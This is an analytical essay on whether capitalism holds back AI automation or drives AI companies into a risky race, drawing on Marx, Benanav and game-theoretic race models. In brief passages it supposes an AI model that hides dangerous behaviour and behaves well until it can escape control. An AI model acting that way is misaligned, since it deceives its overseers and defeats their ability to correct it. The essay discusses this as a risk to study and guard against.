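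In French manufacturing between 1950 and 1973, output grew by 5.9% a year and productivity by 5.2%, so employment rose. By the early twenty-first century, productivity growth had halved to 2.7%, whereas a robot revolution would be expected to raise it. Output growth had fallen much further, to 0.9%, so employment shrank by 1.7% a year. Machines seemed to be destroying jobs faster only because the output growth that used to create new ones had nearly stopped.

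Benanav blames the slowdown on overcapacity. After the Second World War, one country after another built factories to sell to the same world market. Prices fell, then profits, then investment, so output grew more slowly. World manufacturing output grew by 7.1% a year in the 1950s and 1960s, but by only 1.6% a year between the 2008 crisis and 2014. No other industry replaced manufacturing as a source of rapid growth.

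This seriously weakens the claim that a wave of automation was already transforming employment in the 2010s, which *Inventing the Future* comes close to making. It does less to weaken the claim that capitalism holds automation back. A defender of that claim could even adopt Benanav's account as a further mechanism. If competing firms build too many factories and then stop investing because profits have fallen, private ownership is slowing the spread of new machines.

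Some of Benanav's history also supports the argument that cheap labour holds back automation. When foreign competition grew in the 1960s, Silicon Valley companies could have responded with better machines at home, but it was easier to move chip production to low-wage areas, where they used "lower grades of technology".

If overcapacity is the underlying cause, low pay is mostly a symptom, and raising pay would not give firms a reason to expand. The argument also does not prove that productivity would have grown faster under another system. Benanav wants a society that guarantees everyone what they need, but does not think it has to be fully automated.

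He wrote that computers could not yet answer questions or translate documents well enough without human help. This doubt is weaker now that AI agents complete many office tasks on their own. The French figures still stand, but they describe an economy in which machines could do much less.

### What the machines cost now

Economists have begun to measure how much work is worth automating at current prices. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) studied computer vision, software that recognises things in images. They asked workers how accurate a system would have to be, estimated the cost of building one that good, and compared this with the wages it would save. They found that automation would be worthwhile for American businesses in only 23% of vision work, measured by wages. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* puts the technically feasible share at 80% and attributes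 the gap to the cost of fitting a system to each business.

Svanberg and colleagues illustrate this with a small bakery. Its five bakers earn $48,000 each and spend about 6% of their time checking that ingredients haven't spoiled, so using a camera instead would save roughly $14,000 a year. The team's standard estimate is $1,765,000 to build such a system and $242,840 a year to maintain it. Even for a stripped-down version with free data and computing, maintenance alone would cost more than eight times what the bakery saved. On those generous assumptions, the share of vision work worth automating rose only to 49%.

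For the bakery, the size of the business matters much more than low pay. The system costs about the same to build whether it checks flour for five bakers or for five thousand. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, estimated what would happen if businesses shared. When every firm has to build its own system, only 10.8% of vision work is worth automating. When all the firms in the same narrow industry share one, the figure is 96.7%, and for a single system serving the whole economy it is 99.6%. (The 10.8% comes from a different model from the earlier 23%, so it doesn't mean that automation has become less attractive.)

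A socialist could fairly cite these numbers as a measure of what separate ownership costs. If thousands of firms each pay to solve the same problem, or decide that it isn't worth solving alone, a public body could solve it once and give everyone the result. But a private company could also build the system and rent it out, as AI companies already do with their models. The public version would have an advantage if the private seller charged so much that small bakeries stayed away. The private seller might learn more easily what each bakery needed, but would have to persuade each one to buy.

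The same work casts doubt on full automation as a goal. Li and colleagues found that the cost of accuracy rises steeply as it nears perfection, so a firm often does best to automate only part of a task. For a simple yes-or-no judgement, a small system could replace about 80% of the labour, and a medium-sized one 91%. For a task with 500 possible answers, the figures were 35% and 75%. A publicly owned firm would face the same rising costs and often stop short of full automation too, though sharing one system widely makes the last few per cent easier to afford.

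Language models have changed the calculation, because a business can now rent a general-purpose model and give it instructions in plain English. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared people with AI agents, meaning models that carry out a series of steps on a computer. The people charged an average of $24.79 per task, while the agents cost $0.94 or $2.39, depending on the model, or 90% to 96% less. A business saves this money only if the agent's work is good enough to use.

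*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) gives a modern version of the employer's side of Marx's rule that takes this into account. A firm gives a task to AI only when computing power, repeated attempts and human checking together cost no more than having a person do it. If a task takes a person an hour at £30, and checking the AI's version takes 12 minutes at the same rate, the AI can cost at most £24. If checking takes the full hour, the firm saves nothing even when the AI is free.

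Suppose a firm tries the $2.39 agent first. Checking its work takes a tenth of the time a person would need to do the task, which costs about $2.48. If the work is no good, a person does the whole task for $24.79. The agent saves money if it succeeds more than about 20% of the time. If its supplier doubles the price, that threshold rises to about 29%, so the mark-up matters, but much less than whether the agent can do the job.

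Agents were far less reliable than that on harder work in 2025. *Remote Labor Index* (2025) tests them on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. These projects differ from the $24.79 tasks, so the 20% threshold doesn't apply exactly, and agents have improved since then.

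Businesses that already pay for AI don't seem to choose tasks by price. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) found that companies used Anthropic's Claude models more for expensive tasks than for cheap ones. Typical computing and mathematical tasks cost over 50% more than sales tasks, yet they dominated use. Anthropic concluded that cost plays an "immaterial role" in what businesses automate. That goes too far, since its data cover only paying customers and so leave out firms that found Claude too expensive.

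Some work may stay with people even if AI could do all of it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, reports the argument that AI with general human-level abilities would not take over most jobs because they are not worth automating. This would not necessarily be fettering. A socialist planner should also leave a shop's newsletter to a person if the computing power needed to write it would do more good in medical research.

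Marx's rule still matters for people who earn very little. Suppose someone would do the $24.79 task for $5, and checking the agent's work costs 50 cents. The $2.39 agent would now have to succeed about 58% of the time to be worth using. If its supplier doubled the price, one attempt and the checking would cost $5.28, and the firm would keep the worker even if the agent never made a mistake.

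## Why would competition make AI companies race and take risks?

An employer with cheap workers can do without a new machine only as long as every competitor also does without it. The diagnosis that capitalism drives an AI race starts from this pressure to keep up.

The argument that competition makes AI companies race and take risks has two steps, which people often treat as one. The first is that competition makes firms move fast. The second is that it makes them careless, which doesn't follow from the first. For example, two bakeries may race to install the best oven on the market, and that oven may also be the least likely to burn anyone.

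### A penny on every article

Marx illustrated the first step in *Capital* with an example in shillings, each worth twelve pence. A workshop makes 12 articles in a twelve-hour day. Each uses up sixpence of materials and tools, and the day's labour adds another sixpence to its value, so it sells for a shilling. Labour therefore adds six shillings of value a day. Wages are five shillings, which leaves the owner one shilling of profit.

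One owner then finds a way to make 24 articles in the same day. Marx reckons that each is now worth only ninepence, but the going price is still a shilling. To sell twice as many, the owner has to undercut the other workshops, and so charges tenpence. That is still a penny more than each is worth, and the day's profit rises to three shillings.

Marx wrote that competition then forces the other owners to adopt the new method, and that the extra profit vanishes once they have done so. The last two rows of this table follow from his figures.

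| Workshop | Articles a day | Price | Takings | Materials and tools | Wages | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, old method | 12 | 12d | 12s | 6s | 5s | 1s |
| The innovator | 24 | 10d | 20s | 12s | 5s | 3s |
| A rival who keeps the old method | 12 | 10d | 10s | 6s | 5s | −1s |
| Everyone, new method | 24 | 9d | 18s | 12s | 5s | 1s |

After all that effort the owners are back where they began, though their customers pay a quarter less. (If the article is something that workers buy, wages can fall too, and then employers as a group do gain.)

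The innovator earns the extra two shillings a day only until the others catch up. Being first is worth £10 if that takes 100 working days, but only £1 if it takes ten. Quick copying therefore makes inventing less rewarding, but a firm that fails to copy still loses money every day.

*The Gamble*, an essay by Krist WM for the left-wing group Plan C, uses this argument to explain why the heads of AI companies sign warnings about human extinction and then keep building AI. In the essay's version, a baker called Sam buys a dough mixer but still can't rest, because somebody else may find a better machine.

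This explains well why the companies keep building, but it doesn't show that what they build will be dangerous. Nothing in the workshop or bakery examples is dangerous. Krist WM introduces the danger separately, through pollution, unemployment and war, harms most of which Sam can leave to other people.

### Who pays for the damage?

In a different chapter, on the length of the working day, Marx argued that competition makes employers careless. He began with the objection that employers should want reasonable hours for their own sake, because overworked people wear out sooner and replacing them costs money.

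Marx answered that employers could easily replace their workers. He quoted the economist J. E. Cairnes, who had observed that American slave owners took least care of enslaved people where the slave trade could quickly supply others. Marx thought English manufacturers could draw workers from Ireland and the farming districts in much the same way. He concluded that capital was "reckless of the health or length of life of the labourer" unless society compelled it to act otherwise. He blamed this on competition rather than the ill will of individual capitalists.

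His evidence, given in a footnote, is a petition from early 1863. Twenty-six firms with potteries in Staffordshire, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, asked for a law on the working hours of children and others. They said they deplored the existing conditions but could not end them by "any scheme of agreement between the manufacturers".

A second case in the same footnote suggests why. When the price of cotton rose, the mill owners of Blackburn agreed to run their mills for shorter hours until about the end of November 1871. The richer owners, who both spun and wove, used the lower output to expand at the expense of the small firms. The small owners then urged their own workers to campaign for a nine-hour day and promised them money for it.

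The petition is useful evidence because it came from employers. But they may have exaggerated, since an employer criticised for overworking children would rather blame competition. A law can also suit big firms better than small ones, and there is a similar argument about AI. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that in September 2026 several heads of American AI companies publicly supported slowing AI development, and critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect the leading firms.

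Marx's explanation fits some AI harms well. Bengio and colleagues point out that many AI harms fall on third parties, such as people whose faces are used in fake sexual images.

It fits loss of control less well. The owner of a pottery didn't have to breathe the dust, but an AI disaster on the scale that safety researchers fear would also harm the owners of AI companies. Marx did compare capitalists to speculators in a swindle, who all know that a crash is coming and hope it lands on a neighbour. The comparison holds only if owners can get out in time. If nobody can, we need another reason why a company would run the risk.

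### A race with a finishing line

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, uses a short mathematical model to explain why competition would make AI companies race and take risks. In the model, several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI.

- Each team has a capability, c, which chance places anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ.
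- Each chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- A team's score is c − s, because precautions slow it down. The highest score wins.
- The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- Success is worth 1 to the winner and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If a rival succeeds, a losing team gets 1 − e, where e is its *enmity* towards the rival.

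A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum µ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices at which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

If two firms compete, µ and e both equal 1, and neither firm knows how capable either of them is, both choose the same safety level s and each wins half the time. If one firm cuts its safety by a percentage point, its chance of winning rises by a point, and winning instead of losing is worth s to it. But in the half of cases that it would have won anyway, its AI is now a point more likely to cause a disaster. The firm gains s points and loses half a point, so it benefits from cutting safety as long as s is above a half. Both firms therefore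 end up at a half, where the chance of disaster is 50%.

If both firms took full precautions, each would still win half the time and the winner's AI would always work, so the race would be worth twice as much to each of them. Both would prefer this, but a firm that took full precautions alone would probably lose.

With n teams, the same reasoning gives

chance of disaster = 1 − µ ÷ (e × n)

or zero if µ is at least as large as e × n. More teams make things worse because each expects to win less often, and so expects to live with its own shortcuts less often.

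The result changes if the firms know each other's capabilities. Suppose one has a capability of 0.8 and the other 0.6. At full enmity, the weaker firm would take any risk to win. It can score 0.6 by dropping all precautions, so the leader must limit its safety level to 0.2, the size of its lead, and the chance of disaster is 80%. At an enmity of 0.5, the leader can double its safety level to 0.4. To beat it, the weaker firm would have to cut its own safety level below 0.2, and at that level of risk it does no worse by letting the leader win.

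Averaged over all possible capabilities, the formulas in the model give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Maximum capability | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race is always safest when teams don't know how capable they or their rivals are. A team takes more risks if it knows it is weak, or if it is leading and knows a rival is close. Extra teams raise the overall risk, except that they can lower it when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many rivals.

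These percentages assume that each increase in safety slows development by the same amount and that the first powerful AI decides the race for good, so they aren't forecasts. In Marx's workshop example, there is no final winner, because the innovator's advantage lasts only until the others catch up. If AI companies can always copy one another within a few months, coming second is disappointing, but they have little reason to risk everything to avoid it.

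### Would a worse disaster slow them down?

Companies would presumably slow down if the possible disaster were bad enough. *Racing to the Precipice* is of little use for testing this, because each team in its model chooses once and never reacts to the others. Later models that let teams react produce opposite results on this question.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives the bleaker explanation. In its model, the catastrophe appears identically in every player's payoff, so it cancels out when a player compares waiting with going ahead, and its size has no effect on the decision.

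A company can ignore the risk of disaster when deciding whether to race only if it believes that a disaster is just as likely if it waits, because somebody else will build the dangerous system anyway. That could be true for the tenth-best AI company, but it is much harder to believe for the leader.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady pace. The risk of disaster begins when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, and it grows or at least doesn't shrink as that gap widens. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Both firms race if the risk is low, but if it is high, racing no longer makes sense and the leader waits for safety research to catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, both can race or both can hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026)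 similarly argues that self-interest can lead two countries to favour a moratorium if winning isn't worth too much.

A risk of disaster low enough for firms to race can still be frightening. Suppose two equal firms could raise their profits by 20% a year by racing, or by 10% a year without danger by keeping to the pace of safety research. By Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, both firms do better by racing unless the risk of disaster is at least 10% a year. At 5% a year they would race, although a disaster would be more likely than not within 14 years.

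In that case a pact between the two firms wouldn't help, because neither wants the safe pace. Fudenberg and Koh assume for simplicity that the firms count only their own lost profits, which leaves out what everyone else would lose. This problem is closer to Nick Couldry's complaint about developing AI for economic ends than to a problem of rivalry.

Fudenberg and Koh also reverse the 2013 result about knowledge. If firms can hide their progress for a while, restraint becomes harder, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Firms that compete repeatedly can use information to check that their rivals are keeping their word, whereas Armstrong and colleagues' teams could only gamble on it. Repeated competition seems closer to the situation of real AI companies, which release new models several times a year.

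### When speed itself is the danger

AI companies, unlike oven makers, may be unable to go fast without being careless. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models laboratories that can't cut the share of their computing power that goes to safety research, which is fixed at 5%. They choose only how much to spend on making their models more capable. Speed is still dangerous in this model, because safety researchers need time to learn, and a faster laboratory reaches each new level of capability knowing less about safety.

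The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three laboratories racing each other complete this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule set in their joint interest, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be about 4%.

Gan traces most of this difference to two causes. The first is the contest for the commercial prize, since arriving earlier improves a laboratory's chance of winning it. The second is that each laboratory counts only part of the danger it adds. Imagine three companies worth $100 billion each, one of which speeds up and adds three percentage points to the chance that all three are wiped out. The expected loss is $9 billion, but the company that sped up bears only $3 billion of it. (People outside the industry don't appear in the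 sum at all, so even the common rule falls short of what the public might choose.)

Removing the contest first closes more than 90% of the gap in risk between the race and the common rule. But the contest's share of the gap depends on which cause one removes first, and it averages 65% over both orders. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% rather than 75%, that average falls to 44%. The contest matters a good deal in all these versions, but a single figure for its share would be misleading.

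The model also does not prove that competition produces an 18-month race. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, then set the strength of the contest so that three laboratories would choose that speed. If the danger at full speed is below about 12%, no setting produces that choice. The benefit of slowing down also depends on safety research making progress in the meantime. Without that progress, going slowly could just prolong the exposure to danger.

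Gan also finds that if one well-meaning laboratory adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only part of the way, so the industry gets much less than the full benefit. Wedgwood's petition made roughly the same point about pottery. In another of Gan's results, if every laboratory had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety but could still race, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to about 54%.

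### How people behave in a race

People may not behave as the models predict, and some experiments now test this. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game in which two players act as companies. In each round, each player chooses safe development, which moves them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moves them forward one and a half steps but makes a setback more likely. The race lasts at least five rounds and nine on average, and nobody knows when it will end. Whoever is ahead at the end wins a prize.

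A player two steps behind can catch a safe opponent in four rounds by choosing the unsafe option every time. People seem to think this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. Participants also responded to their opponent's choice in the previous round. Their general appetite for risk did not by itself explain their choices.

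This supports the claim that a race changes how much risk people will take, even those who would be careful on their own. It is weaker evidence about catastrophes, because in the game that *Humans Are More Diverse* describes, a setback hits only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would also hit the careful company. Players also have no safety team, board or government to answer to.

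### What left-wing writers add

None of these models explains why a company founded to make AI safe would enter the race. Left-wing writers explain this better.

In the Jacobin article *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, under the heading "Capitalism Makes It Worse", Lovely (2024) argues that companies pursuing profit will keep "externalizing risks the rest of us never agreed to bear". Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told a podcast that he doubted intentions particularly mattered under such intense competitive pressure. Marx had said much the same of mill owners. Hendrycks presumably thought intentions mattered somewhat, since he was also advising Elon Musk's AI company on safety.

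An unnamed developer at a leading laboratory told Lovely that the people in charge mostly believe AI will make money unnecessary, and that they seek profit largely to raise funds. But investors who have put in billions press for a return. *Missing from the Future*, by jodi7768, gives a similar account of OpenAI, which began in 2015 as a non-profit research organisation and changed as its leaders started to worry about rivals and the enormous cost of the work.

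To stay in the race, an AI laboratory needs expensive computers, investors to pay for them, and revenue to satisfy those investors, even if its founders don't care about money. This part of the argument is about capitalism, because a laboratory funded by a government grant would have to satisfy different people.

The same essay also raises the question of how much chatbots are the product of a "billionaire ego-project". That diagnosis is rather different from competition, because if a few men's vanity is driving AI, replacing them would help. A writer can believe both play a part, but then has to say how much each one explains.

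In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), the ecological economist O'Neill and four co-authors, including Vrizzi, put the blame further back, on economic growth. They argue that in a growth-oriented economy the incentives behind AI are competition, profit and speed, which conflict with safety. They also say that developing human-level AI in such an economy would amount to training it to pursue exponential growth. That doesn't follow, because a company that wants to grow can train a model to be honest and to refuse dangerous requests, and may well find that customers prefer it. Their wider point, that the pursuit of growth is itself a danger, is more persuasive and close to Couldry's.

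In the more recent book *Obsolete*, Lovely counts competition between companies as one of four layers of the alignment problem. The others are the technical difficulty of getting machines to do what we want, the question of what we should want, and rivalry between countries. A company could therefore solve the technical problem and still face pressure to release something unsafe.

Owners disagree about restraining AI. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), a review of the book, repeats Lovely's observation that AI has put Musk on the same side as a large American trade union and against the investor Marc Andreessen. The owners of the Staffordshire potteries, who asked for the law themselves, are an earlier example of capitalists not opposing restraint as a class.

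### When care pays

A company can also lose customers by being careless. A bank won't keep paying for a model that invents account balances, and a programmer will drop one that deletes files. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is mostly about how things could go wrong, but it accepts that competition does not always reduce safety, and that legal liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can all change the outcome.

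*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) shows how competition can even make companies more careful. In its economic model, one company makes a language model and several others build products on it. Suppose three airlines use the same language model to answer passengers' questions. Each can win passengers from the others with a chatbot that doesn't insult anyone, so together they spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's profits.

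The company that makes the model could fix the fault once for all three airlines, but it can't charge them for the whole benefit, so it may do too little. Only this discouraging half of Tsoy's result applies to frontier laboratories. The risks Tsoy has in mind are ones customers can see, such as offensive or misleading output.

Reputation and liability also encourage firms to take care, within limits. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reviews the economic research on both. A firm's reputation can push it towards a sensible level of care when buyers can't judge a product for themselves, but this works less well as the number of firms grows or their products become more alike. In theory, some liability generally raises care, but in practice greater liability sometimes has little or no effect on product safety.

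All these incentives are strongest for small, frequent and visible faults. An AI company whose chatbot gives bad tax advice will hear about it within days and may have to pay. A model that behaves well until it is powerful enough to escape control gives customers nothing to complain about beforehand, and if it then causes a catastrophe, no court can make the company pay more than it owns. I therefore expect competition to make AI products polite and dependable in daily use, but to do much less to prevent a rare catastrophe.

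### Companies, ministries and enmity

The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model don't have to be companies, have shareholders or want money. They could be two ministries or two universities. If the reasoning is right, it applies to any rivals who want to be first, including states.

Capitalism can still affect the model's inputs. It tends to increase the number of teams, since anyone who can persuade investors can enter. But it may also reduce enmity, because companies do business with their rivals and sometimes own part of them, whereas hostile governments seldom have a stake in each other's weapons programmes. Google, for example, competes with Anthropic but has also invested in it (Lovely 2024), so Google would gain something if Anthropic won.

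When nobody knows how capable anyone is, only the product of enmity and the number of teams matters. If µ is 1, the chance of disaster is 50% both for five companies with an enmity of 0.4 and for two governments with an enmity of 1. If a single owner controlled all five companies and nobody else in the world was trying to build the same thing, the chance would fall to zero. Under Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions, however, a single owner who wants profit still has a reason not to wait, because even a company with no rivals gives up money by waiting.

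## Can both diagnoses be true at once?

Capitalism could hold back some parts of AI while driving a race in others, or it could do the two at different times. There are at least three ways to reconcile the two diagnoses, and some preserve more of each than others.

### Quick to build, bad at using

Perhaps capitalism races to build technology and then uses it badly, as G. A. Cohen believed in the work on output bias that Bertram discusses. A baker who has to keep up with rivals buys a new oven quickly, but the same pressure keeps the baker from sending staff home early once it is installed. Competition explains both results, so no second theory is needed.

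People who think capitalism is a brake can accept this and still claim use fettering, meaning that capitalism keeps us from using technology as well as we could. But they have to give up the claim that another system would have given us more technology.

Building AI is also hard to separate from using it. Companies pay for new models partly with what they earn from existing ones. If customers hardly used AI, companies would eventually run short of money for the race, unless investors kept funding them in the hope of later profits. A fast race therefore fits better with AI that people use heavily for the wrong things than with AI that hardly anyone uses. A company that releases a half-tested model is also being reckless in both how it builds technology and how it uses it.

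### First a race, then a brake

The second possibility follows the order of events in Marx's 1859 Preface, where property relations first help the forces of production and later fetter them. In *Imperialism, The Highest Stage of Capitalism* (1916), Lenin argued that monopoly grows "precisely out of free competition". On this view, AI companies would race until two or three had beaten or bought the rest. The survivors would then raise prices and shelve whatever threatened their existing products.

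The economists Pagano and Rossi describe a similar reversal, but they attribute both phases to monopoly. They argue that intellectual monopoly, not competition, let the United States catch up quickly when it seemed to be falling behind other Western economies. The same monopoly then left fewer opportunities to invest, and they think it may become the most serious obstacle to the country's future vitality. If they are right, a patent can help the company that holds it grow faster while slowing the wider economy.

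This makes the diagnoses true one after the other rather than at once, and it is hard to test before anybody has won the race. Lenin thought that monopoly could never eliminate competition in the world market completely or for very long, so the second stage might always be partial. If the race ended in a catastrophe, there might be no second stage.

The two camps would also disagree about whether to welcome weaker competition. A company no longer threatened by rivals has less reason to skip safety tests, but also less reason to lower its prices or improve its products.

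### Too much of one kind of research and too little of another

The third possibility is that companies spend too much on research that wins customers from one another and too little on research that benefits everybody. Both diagnoses could then be true of the same companies in the same year. This possibility also has the most support from economic research, which mostly concerns three effects.

A *spillover* is a benefit of research that goes to people who didn't pay for it. If a bakery discovers how to keep bread fresh for a week and can't keep the method secret, other bakeries gain too. Companies ignore these gains when they decide how much to spend on research, so they spend too little.

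*Business stealing* has the opposite effect. Part of what a company earns from a better product is money its rivals lose, and that part doesn't make society richer.

*Duplicated effort* also leads to too much spending, because several companies pay to solve a problem that one of them could have solved. *On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) shows that competition sends too many researchers to "hot" problems even if inventors receive the full value of what they invent. A researcher who joins a crowded field considers their own chance of success but not how much they lower everyone else's.

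### Two companies and three research teams

Suppose two AI companies can hire research teams that cost £25 million each. A team has a 50% chance of solving the problem it works on. If two teams work separately on the same problem, there is a 75% chance that at least one solves it.

The first problem is building a better coding model. The company that builds it first gains £100 million, but £40 million of this is business taken from the other company, so the two together gain only £60 million. If both teams succeed, which was first is random. Customers pay what the model is worth to them, so nobody else gains or loses.

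The second problem is how to detect dangerous behaviour that a model is hiding. A solution would be worth £200 million to society, and anyone could copy it. Each company would gain £40 million no matter who found it, and the public would gain the other £120 million.

| Team | Cost | Expected gain to the company that pays | Expected gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| First capability team | £25m | £50m | £30m |
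| Second capability team, at the other company | £25m | £42.5m | £15m |
| Safety team | £25m | £20m | £100m |

The companies fund both capability teams but not the safety team, because each company pays for a team only if its own gain exceeds £25 million. Of these three teams, society would do best to fund the first capability team and the safety team.

The second capability team is worth so much to its owner mainly because a company that stays out expects to lose £20 million to its rival. If it joins, each company wins 37.5% of the time, and it expects to gain £22.5 million before paying the team. Joining is therefore worth £42.5 million to the company, although it only raises the chance that either company gets the model from 50% to 75%. Once they have paid their teams, both companies are £2.5 million worse off than if neither had started.

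The companies could do better by sharing a safety team. Each would pay £12.5 million and expect to gain £20 million. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) recommends joint safety research to avoid a race to the bottom. But if each company gained only £20 million from the method and the public gained £160 million, they would lose money even with a shared team, and somebody would have to pay for it on the public's behalf.

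Alternatively, one company could keep the method secret and advertise its model as safer. That might make the research profitable, but the rival's model would stay as dangerous as before. If society relied on secrecy to fund safety research, it would get some of the research but lose part of its value.

In the example, companies can hire as many teams as they like. Hopenhayn and Squintani's simplest case has only two researchers, who must choose between two problems. Say the problems are worth £100 million and £60 million, and each researcher has the same 50% chance as before. If both work on the bigger problem, each can expect £37.5 million on average. One who switched could expect only £30 million, so both stay. Together they produce an expected £75 million, but they would produce £80 million if they split up. If good AI researchers are similarly scarce, the prize for capability also draws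 people away from safety.

### Which half has the better evidence?

Studies of ordinary research give good reason to believe in the spillovers. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, tried to separate spillovers from business stealing among American firms. They found that spillovers were much larger, and that research returned at least twice as much to society as to the firms that paid for it. Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018), in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, extended the data to 2015 and estimated the return on extra research at 57.7% for society and 13.6% for the firm.

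They also found signs of a race. When a firm's competitors did more research, its market value fell. A 10% rise in competitors' research was associated with a 5.4% rise in the firm's own research relative to its sales.

Taken at face value, these results support the brake diagnosis, because they suggest that private firms do too little research overall. This makes it harder to defend the claim that AI companies overspend on capability. In the example, if the coding model brought more than £40 million of free benefits to people outside the two companies, the second capability team would be worth its cost.

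But these studies were not designed to measure the harm from a catastrophe. If the coding model also had an expected harm to outsiders of more than £10 million, with no free benefits to offset it, even the first capability team would be a mistake. Whether companies do too much capability research depends on how the spillovers compare with the danger, and we can learn little about that comparison from the returns on ordinary research up to 2015.

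The case that companies underfund safety research is stronger, since spillovers and danger are both reasons to expect underfunding. It applies mainly to exploratory work that anybody could use. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* calls joint research of this kind "essentially a public good", meaning that people can benefit from it whether or not they paid. But the paper also says that nobody knows how much of the research we need is exploratory and how much consists of improving existing methods, which companies already do. Similarly, in Tsoy's model, the company that makes the language model may spend too little on safety training that benefits many firms at once.

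Direct evidence from AI companies is thin. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the previous year's edition of Bengio and colleagues' survey, found direct studies of their safety spending "currently lacking" and relied on economic theory and evidence from other industries. Another reason it gave to expect underspending is that companies pay for precautions now but may not see the benefit for years. Bengio and colleagues noted in 2026 that several leading developers had voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but found little evidence of how well these work over the long term.

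If this third reconciliation is right, safety research is one of the technologies that capitalism holds back. A left accelerationist and a safety researcher could then both complain that a laboratory does too little of it. To call this fettering, they would still need to show that another system would fund the missing research, and public grants already fund some of it under capitalism.

### Is a dangerous machine a force of production?

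Marx and Engels had already combined the two diagnoses in *The German Ideology*. Just after comparing private property to the guilds, they wrote that the forces of production had developed one-sidedly under private property and had become "for the majority destructive forces", while many other forces "could find no application at all within this system".

Marx and Engels gave machinery and money as examples of destructive forces. A power loom is not especially dangerous in itself, so they presumably meant that machinery did harm because of who owned it and the terms on which other people worked at it. A change of ownership could then turn it back into a productive force. This is much less plausible for an AI system that nobody can control, which would be dangerous whoever owned it.

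Refusing to call such a system a force of production would settle the argument by definition. We could then say that a company racing to build uncontrollable AI isn't developing the forces of production, and that a law against it would fetter nothing, but we could exclude any technology we disliked in the same way. The refusal also fits the facts badly, because the same model may write useful software for months before it does something terrible.

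It makes more sense to count the model and the knowledge of how to control it as separate forces of production. A bakery whose staff can light a new oven but can't turn it down is less productive than one whose staff can do both, even if the first has the bigger oven.

By G. A. Cohen's combined test, which is whether output follows a lower path than it could, a society can fetter its forces of production by developing them too recklessly. In the earlier example of two societies, the capitalist one made up for its waste after 48 years because its machines improved by 3% a year and its neighbour's by only 2%. Suppose the faster pace also brought a 1% chance each year of a catastrophe that ended production for good. The capitalist society's expected output would then grow by slightly less than 2% a year, so it would never catch up with its neighbour's.

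### Does a theory that explains both explain anything?

An obvious objection is that a Marxist who accepts both diagnoses can credit competition if AI moves fast and blame fetters if it moves slowly. It is hard to see what evidence could prove this person wrong.

Joshua Cohen made a similar complaint about G. A. Cohen's theory of history. He argued that even if social relations adjust to the growth of productive power, very different societies might satisfy that requirement, so the theory explains little about which of them we get.

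But a theory can reasonably explain opposite results if it also predicts when each will occur, as the theory of tides does for high and low water. The combined view likewise needs to predict which result to expect. The third reconciliation does this by predicting, as neither diagnosis does alone, that companies will spend according to how much of a project's benefit they can keep for themselves, not how much good it does in total.

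The table sets out what we might observe if each view were right. "Combined view" here means the third reconciliation.

| What to look at | Favours the brake | Favours the race | Favours the combined view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace | Public or non-profit laboratories with similar resources improve AI faster than companies do | Companies bring releases forward when a rival is close | Progress is fast on whatever sells and slow on whatever anyone can copy |
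| Direction of use | Useful applications go unbuilt because the people who need them can't pay | Products reach customers before testing is finished | Rivals build near-identical products while cheap public uses wait |
| Idle capability | Companies shelve safe, working systems to protect prices or older products | Companies release almost everything they have | Systems that win customers come out at once, and those that mainly help other people stay unused |
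| Safety spending | It is low even at a company with no close rival | It falls as rivals get closer | It is high for faults that customers notice and low for methods that rivals could copy |
| Response to a new rival | The company releases something useful that it had been holding back | The company cuts its testing | The company spends more on capability and visible safety, but not on shared safety research |

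A company may hold back a model because it is dangerous, which would count against a reckless race without showing that capitalism is a brake on AI. It would help to know whether the company releases the model as soon as a rival launches something similar. Rapid progress is weak evidence of recklessness, because a company can hurry and still test thoroughly.

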